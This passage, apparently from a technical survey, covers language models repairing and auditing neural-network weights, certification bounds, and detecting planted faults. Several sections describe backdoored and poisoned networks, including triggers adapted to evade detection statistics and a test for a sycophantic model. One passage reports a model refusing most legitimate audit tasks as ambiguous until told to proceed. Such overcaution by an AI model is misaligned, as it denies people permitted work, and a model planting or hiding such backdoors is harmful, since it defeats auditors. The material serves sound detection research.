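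In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 138 damaged networks to repair. Astra could run Python programs and execute each network up to 50 times, but not train it. It repaired 84 networks. It succeeded in all 59 cases where the weights alone determined the right answer, but in only 25 of the 79 where success depended on real data it could not see, such as photographs. The researchers counted a failure only if they had demonstrated a repair that followed the same rules, so the tasks were possible.

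In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra relied on unchecked false assumptions across all kinds of task. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a selection of the hardest tasks. Marasini and colleagues found that none of the models they tested repaired a language model nearly as well as a gradient-based fix did.

These results favour using a language model to propose repairs and a separate checker to accept or reject them. They also suggest that the checker is most necessary for repairs that depend on behaviour on real data, which are the most likely to fail and the hardest to specify formally.

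### A tractor controller

Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, moved networks written by language models from simulation to a field. The controller has only 253 weights. Every 0.05 seconds, it uses the tractor's position, its steering angle and the path ahead to calculate how quickly to turn the wheels.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each did two jobs. They adapted a network trained for a tractor with faster steering, and they wrote a controller into a network whose weights were all zero. They could not run code. After each proposal, software simulated the controller on 64 paths and reported the results, up to 25 times per job.

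The controllers went through several checks before they drove the tractor:

- **Unseen paths.** Oksanen simulated each final controller on 512 new paths. The original network had left the path by more than 2 metres on 352 of them. Three of the new controllers had no such failures, and Fable's adapted one had a single failure.
- **Stability.** A linear model of the tractor and controller showed that small steering errors die away with each final controller.
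- **Stated design.** Oksanen compared the control laws that the language models had described with the actual response of the networks. In Fable's controller written from zero, they agreed to within 3%.

None of these checks proves safety. Having no failures on 512 random paths gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar paths is below about 0.6%. The stability analysis is exact for the linear model, but it applies only to small deviations from straight driving and leaves out steering limits.

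Stability alone was also too weak a test. In a separate experiment, Fable adapted the network ten times without any simulation. Eight of the results were stable in the linear model, but only two of those eight completed all 512 paths. The other six failed on at least 21 paths each.

The field run took place on 12 November 2026, with an operator in the cab and the tractor moving at about 1 metre per second. The path avoided steep slopes and stayed at least 6 metres from the edge of the field. All eight controllers, including the four from language models, drove their parts of the 2.8-kilometre path without intervention. Their typical errors ranged from 12.6 to 27.8 centimetres, compared with 18.5 for pure pursuit, a standard steering method. The best controller from a language model was the adapted one that had failed on a simulated path, with a typical error of 19.8 centimetres in the field.

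This is good evidence that such weights can work on a real machine, but it comes from one tractor, one speed and one field. The operator, the low speed and the distance from the edge provided protection that the network's own checks did not.

The two language models also repaired the network in very different ways. Astra changed 144 of the 253 weights and kept much of the original design. Fable set 227 weights to zero and wrote a new controller into the rest, which makes its version a new network for an auditor's purposes. Oksanen concludes that the specification should state whether to keep or replace the existing network.

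### Which edits need a new certificate

An edit voids every earlier certificate for the network unless a proof covers the edited weights. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing a single weight can affect a network's output everywhere. The original running example meets y ≤ 1 with no margin, so even raising one output weight from 1 to 1.001 breaks that requirement.

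Small edits are more likely to preserve a network's other properties. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports experiments in which changing weights by up to 5% altered none of the verification results. It therefore recommends limiting the size of a repair, although a tight limit can make the original fault impossible to fix. These experiments can guide the search for a repair, but the repaired network still has to be verified.

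Tests are also a poor substitute for exact checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights in networks they had proved exact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, or 7.4%. Their exact checks classified every change correctly.

Some edits keep a certificate valid. The new weights may lie inside an already certified region, or fixed code after the network, such as a clamp, may enforce the requirement whatever the weights are. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic, although the new order of addition may change the rounding. In each case, somebody has to confirm that the certificate still holds for the delivered file.

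Otherwise the checker has to run again on every requirement, including those the edit was not meant to affect. For small networks, this is fast enough to do after every edit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' certificates each took about a minute or less to compute.

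## Bounding the error rate when no proof is possible

Some requirements can't be written as a formula that a verifier could check on every input. For example, nobody can specify exactly which emails are urgent, so nobody can prove that a network sorts them correctly. An auditor can still certify an upper limit on the network's error rate if labelled examples are available from the same source as the data the network will process in use.

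### Testing on fresh examples

Suppose a generated network sorts 3,000 randomly chosen emails without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. A network with a higher failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

If the network makes k mistakes in n tests, the limit is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer mistakes would still have a probability of at least 5%. This calculation, called binomial tail inversion, gives a limit of 0.26% for three mistakes in 3,000 tests and 0.56% for ten. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that every step of its proof is an equality, so the bound has essentially no slack. The Hoeffding margin used earlier for weight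 regions is much looser and would give 2.2% even for a perfect score on 3,000 emails. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should routinely report this kind of bound, but most work on weight generators still reports accuracy without one.

The bound requires that the emails be independent draws from the stream the network will serve, and that nobody has used them to build or choose the network. It doesn't depend on how many weights the network has or whether its generator is honest.

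### Choosing among candidates

Because generating a network is cheap, a developer might generate 100 candidates and keep one that passes all 3,000 tests. A bad candidate has a small chance of passing by luck, and with 100 candidates these chances add up to at most 100·e^(−3000p). Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = ln(100/0.05)/3000,

or about 0.25% instead of 0.1%. The penalty grows slowly, and even a million candidates would raise the limit only to 0.56%. The developer can also avoid it by choosing the network with one set of emails and certifying it with another.

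The formula assumes that the test results did not influence the candidates. In a repair loop, the generator may tailor each new network to the test emails the last one got wrong. The number of networks it made then understates how many it could have made, so the final network needs a fresh test set.

A similar problem affects a generator that serves many users. At 95% confidence, up to 50 in every 1,000 certificates may be false on average. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 are true, the auditor must use ln(1000/0.05) in the formula, which raises the limit for a perfect score on 3,000 tests to 0.33%.

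### Hypernetworks that issue their own certificates

When labelled examples are scarce, the generator may need all of them to make the network. Leblanc and colleagues built hypernetworks that use the same small labelled dataset to make a classifier and to compute its risk certificate. Reusing the data would normally invalidate the certificate, because the generator could have copied the right answers into the weights. They prevent that by passing everything the generator learns about the task through a short message.

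A message of b bits can produce at most 2ᵇ different networks, so the limit on the error rate has to cover only 2ᵇ candidates. With 64 bits and no mistakes on 2,000 examples, the limit on the error rate is ln(2⁶⁴/0.05)/2000, or 2.4%. It stays the same even if the network has millions of weights. By contrast, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that classical bounds based on the weights themselves exceed 100% once a network has about 100,000 parameters.

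The decoder is the part of the hypernetwork that turns the message into weights. Its size doesn't matter either, but it must be fixed before anyone sees the new task's examples. Leblanc and colleagues train it on other tasks.

In the first design, an encoder summarises the dataset as a list of numbers, μ, each between −1 and 1. Software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number, and a decoder turns the result into weights. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the average error of a network drawn at random in this way. Because the noise hides fine detail, a list of 128 numbers counts as at most 92 bits in the bound, whereas 128 ordinary 32-bit numbers would count as 4,096.

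The second design uses sample compression. The hypernetwork picks a few examples from the dataset and builds the classifier from only those examples, sometimes adding a short binary message. The certificate counts mistakes only on the examples the hypernetwork did not pick, and adds a penalty that grows with the number of possible choices. Choosing 8 examples out of 2,000 adds about the same penalty as a 72-bit message. A third design combines selected examples with a noisy message, but in the main experiments the version with the best validation error selected no examples, which made it identical to the first design.

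### A worked example

For the noisy message, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m examples,

kl(q, p) ≤ (D + ln(2√m/δ))/m.

Here q is the observed error rate and p the true one, both averaged over the noise. D is the divergence, which measures how far the message's distribution is from a standard one chosen in advance. It equals half the sum of the squares of the numbers in μ. The function kl measures the gap between two error rates:

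kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Take 1,000 examples, an observed error of 2%, a divergence of 10 and 95% confidence.

1. ln(2√1000/0.05) is 7.14.
2. The right-hand side is (10 + 7.14)/1000, or 0.0171.
3. kl(0.02, p) is 0.0121 at p = 5% and reaches 0.0171 just below p = 5.8%.

The true error is therefore at most about 5.8%. The limit would be 4.2% with a divergence of 0 and 12.2% with a divergence of 64, the maximum possible with 128 numbers.

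A fresh test set gives a tighter limit, 2.9% for 20 mistakes in 1,000 examples. Even if the developer generated the network from 500 examples and tested it on the other 500, 10 mistakes would give a limit of 3.4%. The PAC-Bayes certificate is therefore worthwhile only if holding out those examples for testing would make the network considerably worse. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which certifies language models, also finds that a plain bound on test loss is the tightest available in its setting.

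### How loose the certificates were

Leblanc and colleagues tested their hypernetworks on new tasks, each of which involved telling two classes apart. They used 34 tasks with up to 2,000 examples each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 50 tasks with up to 200 examples each from CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over these tasks. The last row shows a control that ignores the dataset and always outputs the same network.

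| What passes through the generator | MNIST: certified limit | MNIST: test error | CIFAR-100: certified limit | CIFAR-100: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 noisy numbers | 59.7% | 15.0% | 97.4% | 29.5% |
| Selected examples only (8 for MNIST, 4 for CIFAR-100) | 35.2% | 27.8% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| One example and a binary message (64 bits for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-100) | 28.0% | 15.5% | 74.5% | 30.5% |
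| Nothing | 53.3% | 49.7% | 54.4% | 50.6% |

The best MNIST certificate, 28.0%, is nearly twice the test error but far better than the 68.4% from the best earlier method. The CIFAR-100 certificates are useless because a coin toss would already achieve an error rate of 50%. The main reason is the small number of examples. A 128-bit message is so long compared with 200 examples that even a network with no observed mistakes would get a limit of about 39%.

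The control has the best CIFAR-100 certificate but the worst test error. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) explains that upper limits on two errors do not show which true error is smaller. A developer who picks a generator by its certificates alone could pick one that has learned nothing.

Another weakness of the first row is that its limits apply to the average over all the networks that the noise might produce, but a user receives only one. Leblanc and colleagues also computed a limit for a single drawn network, which was 77.0% for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-100. The sample-compression certificates apply directly to the delivered network.

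In another experiment, each task rearranged some of the pixels in the digit images. With 100 swaps, the design with a binary message had a certified limit of 3.5% and a test error of 2.4%. The control did nearly as well, with a limit of 4.3% and a test error of 3.7%, because the tasks were so similar that one network could do them all. When the tasks instead shuffled the digits' labels, the combined design failed to generalise to new tasks. Leblanc and colleagues suspect that their encoder, which processes each example separately and averages the results, was too simple.

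### Short descriptions of adapters

Leblanc and colleagues suggest that their approach could certify models with billions of parameters if a compact message could describe the part that changes between tasks, such as an adapter. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) provide some support for this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, although they trained their adapters instead of generating them. They adapted five language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. Standard LoRA adapters never produced a useful certificate. On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 examples, the adapters' compressed descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or more than two bits per example.

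They then used an adapter with as little as one trainable number per layer, which adjusts the layer through fixed random matrices. For a model with 32 layers, 2-bit numbers take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they share one scale across all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. On BeaverTails, these adapters had certified limits of 16.9% to 22.6%. An 80-bit description accounts for less than one percentage point of such a limit, and the rest is the judge's observed error. The adapters' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than that of standard LoRA.

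*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to obtain bounds for language models trained by reinforcement learning. A hypernetwork might avoid some of the loss in accuracy, because its decoder could expand an 80-bit message into a full-sized adapter and the certificate would still count only the 80 bits. This follows from the theorem, but none of these papers tests it.

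Lamb and colleagues prefer such certificates to held-out tests because labelled safety data can be scarce and a held-out test reveals little about why a model generalises. The first reason matters to an auditor, but mainly when the dataset is small. With 300,000 examples, setting aside 3,000 for testing still leaves 99% for training.

### Certifying one network through another

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound a network's error by adding the error of a simpler surrogate network to the rate at which the two disagree, the same rule used earlier for near-copies. They certify the surrogate with labelled data, then count disagreements on unlabelled data and apply binomial tail inversion to the count to bound the disagreement rate.

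For a digit classifier with a test error of 0.50%, their best upper bound on the error rate was 1.79%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test error of 5.84%, it was 17.36%. Each bound holds with at least 99% confidence. Both came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so an ordinary test-set bound was again tighter than those from more elaborate methods.

This method would suit a generator that makes many versions of a network for the same task. Suppose one version has a certified error limit of 0.1%, and a new version disagrees with it on 15 of 3,000 unlabelled inputs. The disagreement rate is at most 0.77%, so the new version's error is at most 0.87%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in this result is 90%. Bazinet and colleagues also used the method to compare language models with compressed copies of themselves. The best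 4-bit copies had a disagreement bound of about 2%, which limits how much the compression could have reduced accuracy.

### Returning several answers

A developer can let the network return a set of answers and certify how often the set contains the right one, instead of certifying a low error rate. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022) describes the basic method, a form of conformal prediction. The network scores every possible answer, and the set includes those above a threshold, which the developer sets using labelled examples. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the set misses the right answer at most 5% of the time, the threshold may allow no more than 38 misses in 1,000 examples.

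*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) extends the idea to other measures of loss. The guarantee holds for any network, but an inaccurate one needs large sets to meet it. An email sorter that always answers "urgent or not urgent" is never wrong but gives no useful information, so the specification should also limit the size of the sets.

### One network or future tasks

All the certificates so far concern a network that already exists, but a buyer choosing a generator wants to know how often it will succeed on tasks nobody has requested yet.

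*PeFLL* (Scott, Zakerinia and Lampert, 2023) proves a bound of this second kind for a hypernetwork that makes personalised models for phones and other devices. Each device summarises some of its data as a short descriptor, and a server turns the descriptor into weights. The bound is on the expected loss over future devices, so it is still meaningful for a device with no labelled data, whose model nobody could test. Like Text2Weight's goal, however, it concerns only an average, so some devices may receive a bad model.

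Such bounds assume that past and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, point out that the average error rate has two reasonable definitions when tasks have different amounts of data. Suppose nine customers have 100 examples each and an error rate of 20%, while a tenth has 9,100 examples and an error rate of 1%. The error rate is 18.1% when averaged over customers but 2.7% when averaged over examples, so a specification should state which average it uses.

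An auditor can estimate the share of successful tasks directly:

1. Draw tasks at random from the requests that the generator is likely to receive, leaving out any used to train it.
2. Run the generator once on each, with fresh noise if it uses noise.
3. Check every generated network against the specification.
4. Count the tasks that fail and apply binomial tail inversion to the count.

If none of 100 tasks fails, the generator's failure rate on future tasks is at most 3% with 95% confidence. If four fail, the limit is about 9%. Testing each network on more examples does not reduce these limits, because the sample size is the number of tasks.

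Step 3 may itself rely on sampling. Suppose the specification requires an error rate below 1%, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that no bad network among the 100 passes. Each network must then get all of about 760 fresh examples right, so checking all 100 networks takes about 76,000 labelled examples. The combined confidence in the two statements is 90%.

Published experiments often use too few tasks to establish a low upper limit on the error rate. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests a hypernetwork on 14 kinds of puzzle, withholding one kind at a time. Even if all 14 tests succeeded, the limit would be 19%, and each success would come from a slightly different hypernetwork, trained on the other 13 kinds. Leblanc and colleagues' 34 MNIST tasks would give a limit of 8.4% at best, and those tasks are not independent because they all involve the digit 0 or 1. Text2Weight's 7,200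 held-out tasks would be enough, but Tian and colleagues report average accuracy instead of the share of tasks that reached a threshold.

### Where these bounds fail

A text descriptor supplies no labelled data, so if a user types "sort my urgent emails", somebody has to label emails before anyone can certify the network's error rate. Certifying a rate below 1% takes at least 299 labelled emails, all of which the network must classify correctly.

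Labels are more useful with a text descriptor, because the generator never sees them. If the user wrote the text before looking at any results, every labelled example counts as a fresh test. If the user keeps rewording the text until the network scores well, the text can pass information about the labels to the generator. With a fixed generator that uses no noise, a text of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10⁸⁰ networks, and the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score on 3,000 emails rises from 0.1% to about 6%.

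The data may also change after certification. Suppose a company's network always fails on emails in Welsh, which make up 0.1% of the test stream. If the company opens an office in Cardiff and the share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to at least 20%. Lamb and colleagues say that any change to the model being judged, its settings or the prompts it receives requires a new certificate. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) handles the case where some classes become more or less common. More generally, if no input becomes more than r times as common as before, the failure rate is at most r times the old limit. An auditor can use this rule only if someone can justify a value for r, and no finite r covers new kinds of input.

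Rare failures barely affect an average error rate, even when they are disastrous. A dosing network with a certified failure rate of 0.1% could make 1,000 dangerous errors in a million doses. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. It usually takes fewer tests to draw a separate test set from the dangerous cases, such as patients with failing kidneys, and give that group its own error limit.

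Finally, an attacker can search for inputs that make a network fail. If the network fails on one input in 1,000, trying random inputs will reveal a failure after about 1,000 attempts on average, and a clever search may need far fewer. Even millions of random tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary data. Adding known attacks to the test set helps only against similar attacks. Protecting against every attack requires a proof that covers every permitted input.

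## Reading the weights for faults the specification missed

In the running example, y can fall when x2 rises. The proof that y stays at or below 1.6 does not reveal this, because the specification doesn't cover it. Tests have the same weakness, since someone has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as an error. An auditor might therefore read the weights to look for faults that nobody thought to check for.

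### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

The simplest automatic readers predict a network's accuracy from statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights. They learn this relationship from a collection of tested networks and don't look for particular faults. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which such a predictor explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy between networks without running them on any data.

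These predictors may work only on networks like those they were trained on. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, fitted one to 60 CIFAR-10 classifiers from four families, with a different nonlinear function for each family. When the training set included other networks from the same family, the predictor's average error was 7.5 percentage points, against 12.2 for always guessing the average accuracy. When they withheld a whole family from training, the error on that family was 19.4 points, against 15.3 for guessing. On 60 classifiers of handwritten digits, the predictor did worse than guessing in both tests.

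A new weight generator in effect produces a new family of networks, so an auditor should not trust a predictor fitted only to conventionally trained ones. A predictor fitted to the generator's own output could help a developer discard poor candidates before testing them, but it estimates only overall accuracy, which a backdoor would barely change.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks. These networks are tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, which sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. Software cuts each weight matrix into rows, and a learned layer converts each row into a vector that the language model can process like a word. Each vector carries a label for the matrix it came from. After the vectors, the language model receives a question in plain English, such as whether the network has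 dead neurons.

The first experiment tested whether the language model could use the weights at all, by training it to predict a network's output. When it had to compute a whole block of the network in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could get by ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99% only when it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

In one auditing study, researchers trained a language model to answer 17 questions about roughly 4,400 networks. None of the networks had a backdoor, but some had harmless abnormalities, such as added noise or enlarged attention weights. The researchers then tested the model on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, combining its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

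The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on one kind of backdoor, where the trigger is the first token, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. The table breaks down the mixture by kind and compares the oracle with a hand-written statistic based on the attention weights.

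| Kind of backdoor | Oracle | Hand-written statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Trigger in first position, adapted to evade statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger in first position, much weaker effect | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |

The statistic works well on one attack but is close to useless on two of the others. The oracle is more consistent, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know what attack to expect. But Kabra and colleagues did not try a smaller detector trained on the same networks, so the oracle's advantage may not come from using a language model.

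The oracle raises too many false alarms to use on its own. At the setting that detects 94% of first-position backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 generated networks had such a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would be backdoored. It could still narrow which networks to examine more closely. It would be hard to scale because its input grows with the number of weights and becomes impractically long beyond a few million.

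### What general-purpose models can read

Takehi and colleagues, whose experiments on writing weights are described earlier, also asked GPT-6 Astra to read weights without special training. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. In the other results Maier lists, Astra named the right game for all four networks it saw and the right shape for three networks that draw shapes. It also named the training language of three small language models in six out of six attempts, although it chose from three candidates and its confidence was only 48–62%.

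The games were easier to recognise than it might seem, because the prompt labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each first-layer weight belongs to one cell of the game's grid. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a heatmap, in which Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom.

When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, Astra's accuracy fell to chance, which confirmed that its answers depended on them. They then trained networks on three games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found all nine holes, and when it read an earlier network that used only six, it found exactly those six. But it misread the action that hits a mole as one the player avoids. In another game, it never identified that the spaceship was firing the hazards. Astra tended to make mistakes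 about how a network behaves, which is what an auditor mainly needs to know.

Astra did worse on hidden behaviour in language models. Takehi and colleagues gave it two copies of a model with 270 million parameters, one of which they had trained to be sycophantic (to agree with its user). All four of Astra's attempts to identify the sycophantic copy from the weights alone failed. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it identified the right copy in all three pairs it was given, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

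Goworek and colleagues ran a similar test on language models of 190 million parameters that produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra read the weights of two models as text and had to pick the poisoned one. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poisoned model had been trained separately from the clean one, with poisoned text throughout. When the poisoned model was the clean one with some extra training, Astra succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, a result that random guessing would match or beat 17% of the time. Astra never found the trigger. With the separately trained models, it found traces that probably came from the gibberish, but misidentified them as the trigger.

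Networks written by language models are much easier to read than trained networks. Two language models had already translated Astra's Breakout network into equivalent Python. Goworek and colleagues had the same two models translate three other models' Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched the networks in every game state tested and reproduced their mistakes. An auditor could therefore check that a program agrees with its network, then review the short program instead of thousands of weights. The networks that hypernetworks and diffusion models generate usually resemble trained ones, so this probably won't work as well for them.

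### An audit of clinical networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted known faults in small networks and asked a language model to find and repair them. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Each reads eight numbers and either sends the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. It should escalate a request if any of four rules applies:

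- The minimum dose for the tumour is above the maximum dose allowed there.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the target to respect the jawbone's dose limit.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- The request names a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

The main panel had 21 networks with 433 parameters each. Twelve were trained on data in which one rule applied only when another did too, so they never learned to apply the first rule by itself. Three had learned an outdated dose threshold for the spinal cord, which was off by 3 gray (Gy). Three had a hidden trigger that made them send requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The last three had none of these faults.

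Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no data, and it could not run code. For comparison, it also tested some of the networks as black boxes, choosing up to 150 requests and seeing only the results.

| Planted fault | Found from the weights | Parameters changed in repair | Found by a simple statistic | Found by black-box testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule hidden | 12 of 12 | 1 to 53 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
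| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Opus named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions on about 420,000 test requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18. Retraining on correctly labelled requests also removed the faults but changed nearly every parameter. Opus also found and repaired a hidden jawbone rule in four larger networks, with 1,377 or 4,801 parameters.

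Every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network was switched to 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. In most of these cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

The shifted threshold shows what this kind of reading involves. The software divides doses by 10, so a unit that compares the lowest achievable cord dose with the requested limit computes roughly

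relu(w·(lowest dose − limit)/10 + b).

The unit switches on when the lowest dose exceeds the limit by −10b/w. For example, with w = 2 and b = −0.54, it switches on at 2.7 Gy above the limit. The first such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy above the limit in the three faulty networks, and at 0.03 Gy or less in all the others. A short script can make the same calculation, but somebody has to know that the threshold might be wrong. Opus chose its own checks without being told what kind of fault to expect.

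But Opus had the complete rules, so the audit mostly tested whether it could find violations of a known specification. Ordinary testing was much better at finding them. Running all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty network from every healthy one. Black-box testing took two to three minutes per network, whereas reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a formal verifier would also do better on networks this small.

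Four pilot networks in the study also had a fault that nobody had planted. Because of gaps in the training data, they sent 24–28% of requests to automated planning when the only problem was a missing structure. Opus audited all four and found the planted fault in each, but never reported the accidental one. This is the study's best evidence about unexpected faults, and it suggests that a reader may stop looking after finding one explanation.

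Opus also had trouble recognising healthy networks. Of the five it read, it cleared two without pressure. It cleared a third only when told to answer immediately, and called that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth, and its "repair" made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Technical interruptions affected these audits more than the others, so the result may somewhat understate Opus's ability. But clearing a network is also harder than finding a fault, because it requires working out what all the units do together, whereas a single faulty unit can be enough to reveal a fault.

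### Computation or access to the weights

Another clinical study suggests that reading the weights may be unnecessary for many faults. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a type of stroke. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra had to describe each network with a simple formula, and succeeded if the formula reproduced at least half of the planted effect.

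Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a threshold effect in all three runs but the combined effect of two laboratory values in only one of three. In the two failed runs, it reported that it couldn't carry out its planned calculation, and it approximated the network around a single typical patient instead.

With a calculator that could run the network, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs on networks with a planted relationship, the largest of which had 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks without one. In 18 of these 60 runs, Astra could get the network's predictions from the calculator but could not see the weights, and the results were just as good.

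Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. Using the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A script that searched through combinations of characteristics found almost the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70. The researchers knew what sort of group to look for when they designed the script.

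These results mean an auditor could check a supplier's network for many faults without receiving the weights. But the planted faults affected large parts of the input range or about 4% of patients, so ordinary queries could find them. A narrow trigger is harder to find this way. Nusrat and Nusrat's black-box tests detected one of three triggers, and confirming it required a test set with many extra requests near the trigger.

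The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra refused. When told only to answer the request, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that they were mathematically ambiguous. When told to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. An auditor should therefore never treat a refusal as evidence that the weights have no faults.

### Understanding the function or recognising a pattern

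A reader may give the right answer because it has worked out what the network computes, or because the weights resemble those of networks it already knows. Changing the weights without changing the function can help distinguish the two. For example, since relu(2z) equals 2·relu(z), doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output the same. A reader that follows the function should give the same answer before and after the change.

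*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to small networks that each encode a picture of one of six shapes. A reader based on weight statistics identified the shape correctly for 96.7% of the networks, but for only 24.2% after the researchers reordered and rescaled the hidden units. Bringing all units to a standard scale and ignoring their order gave 97.5% accuracy both before and after the change. Auditors should standardize the units in this way before they use any statistic that depends on scale. A reader that used each network's outputs at 81 points was 100% accurate both before and after the change.

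The changes affected language models much less. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, and that of another OpenAI model, Sol, from 86.7% to 79.4%. Some of the drop may be chance, because the models also gave different answers when shown the same weights twice. A statistical test found no significant change in the pattern of answers for either model, but with only 60 networks it could have missed one. Liu and Yang made similar changes to two clinical networks, and Astra described almost the same effects as it had before the changes.

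A stable answer still doesn't prove that the reader's answer is based on the computation, because a reader that relies on a statistic unaffected by the change will also give the same correct answer. Kumar and Najan therefore run the opposite test. They swap the output weights of different hidden units, which changes the function but keeps each layer's statistics the same. Suppose the running example had output weights of 1 and 0.5. At the input (0.9, 0.3), where h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0.2, the output is 0.7. Swapping the weights changes it to 0.5, although the output layer still contains the same two numbers.

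A reader that relies on the layer's statistics should repeat its old answer, while one that follows the computation should give the new one. For the test to be informative, three conditions must hold:

- The statistics alone must predict the right answer for the original networks, since otherwise no reader could be relying on them.
- The swap must change the answer in a way that other swaps would not.
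- The auditor must know which model gave the answers.

None of the four sets of ordinary networks that Kumar and Najan tried met all three conditions, so they built small networks in which a shortcut gave the right answer about 95% of the time. On inputs where the swap changed the answer, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer in 90.6% of cases and the old one in 1.0%. It did nearly as well in a second, preregistered experiment, and a DeepSeek model gave the new answer in 77.1% of cases. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning first, it was no more accurate than when it couldn't see the weights.

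This is good evidence that some language models can follow a network's computation, but the networks had only 67 parameters. Qwen used about 25,000 tokens to work out four answers for each network, and a Text2Weight classifier has nearly 250 times as many weights.

On much larger networks, language models seem to guess what they can't read from the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave image classifiers with about 125,000 weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10 and correctly noticed that the ten outputs formed a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). Ahmed then rearranged the outputs without changing the network's accuracy. Opus found the groups in their new positions but still assumed the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it misidentified all nine pairs of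 classes that it interpreted, for example mistaking cars and trucks for deer and horses.

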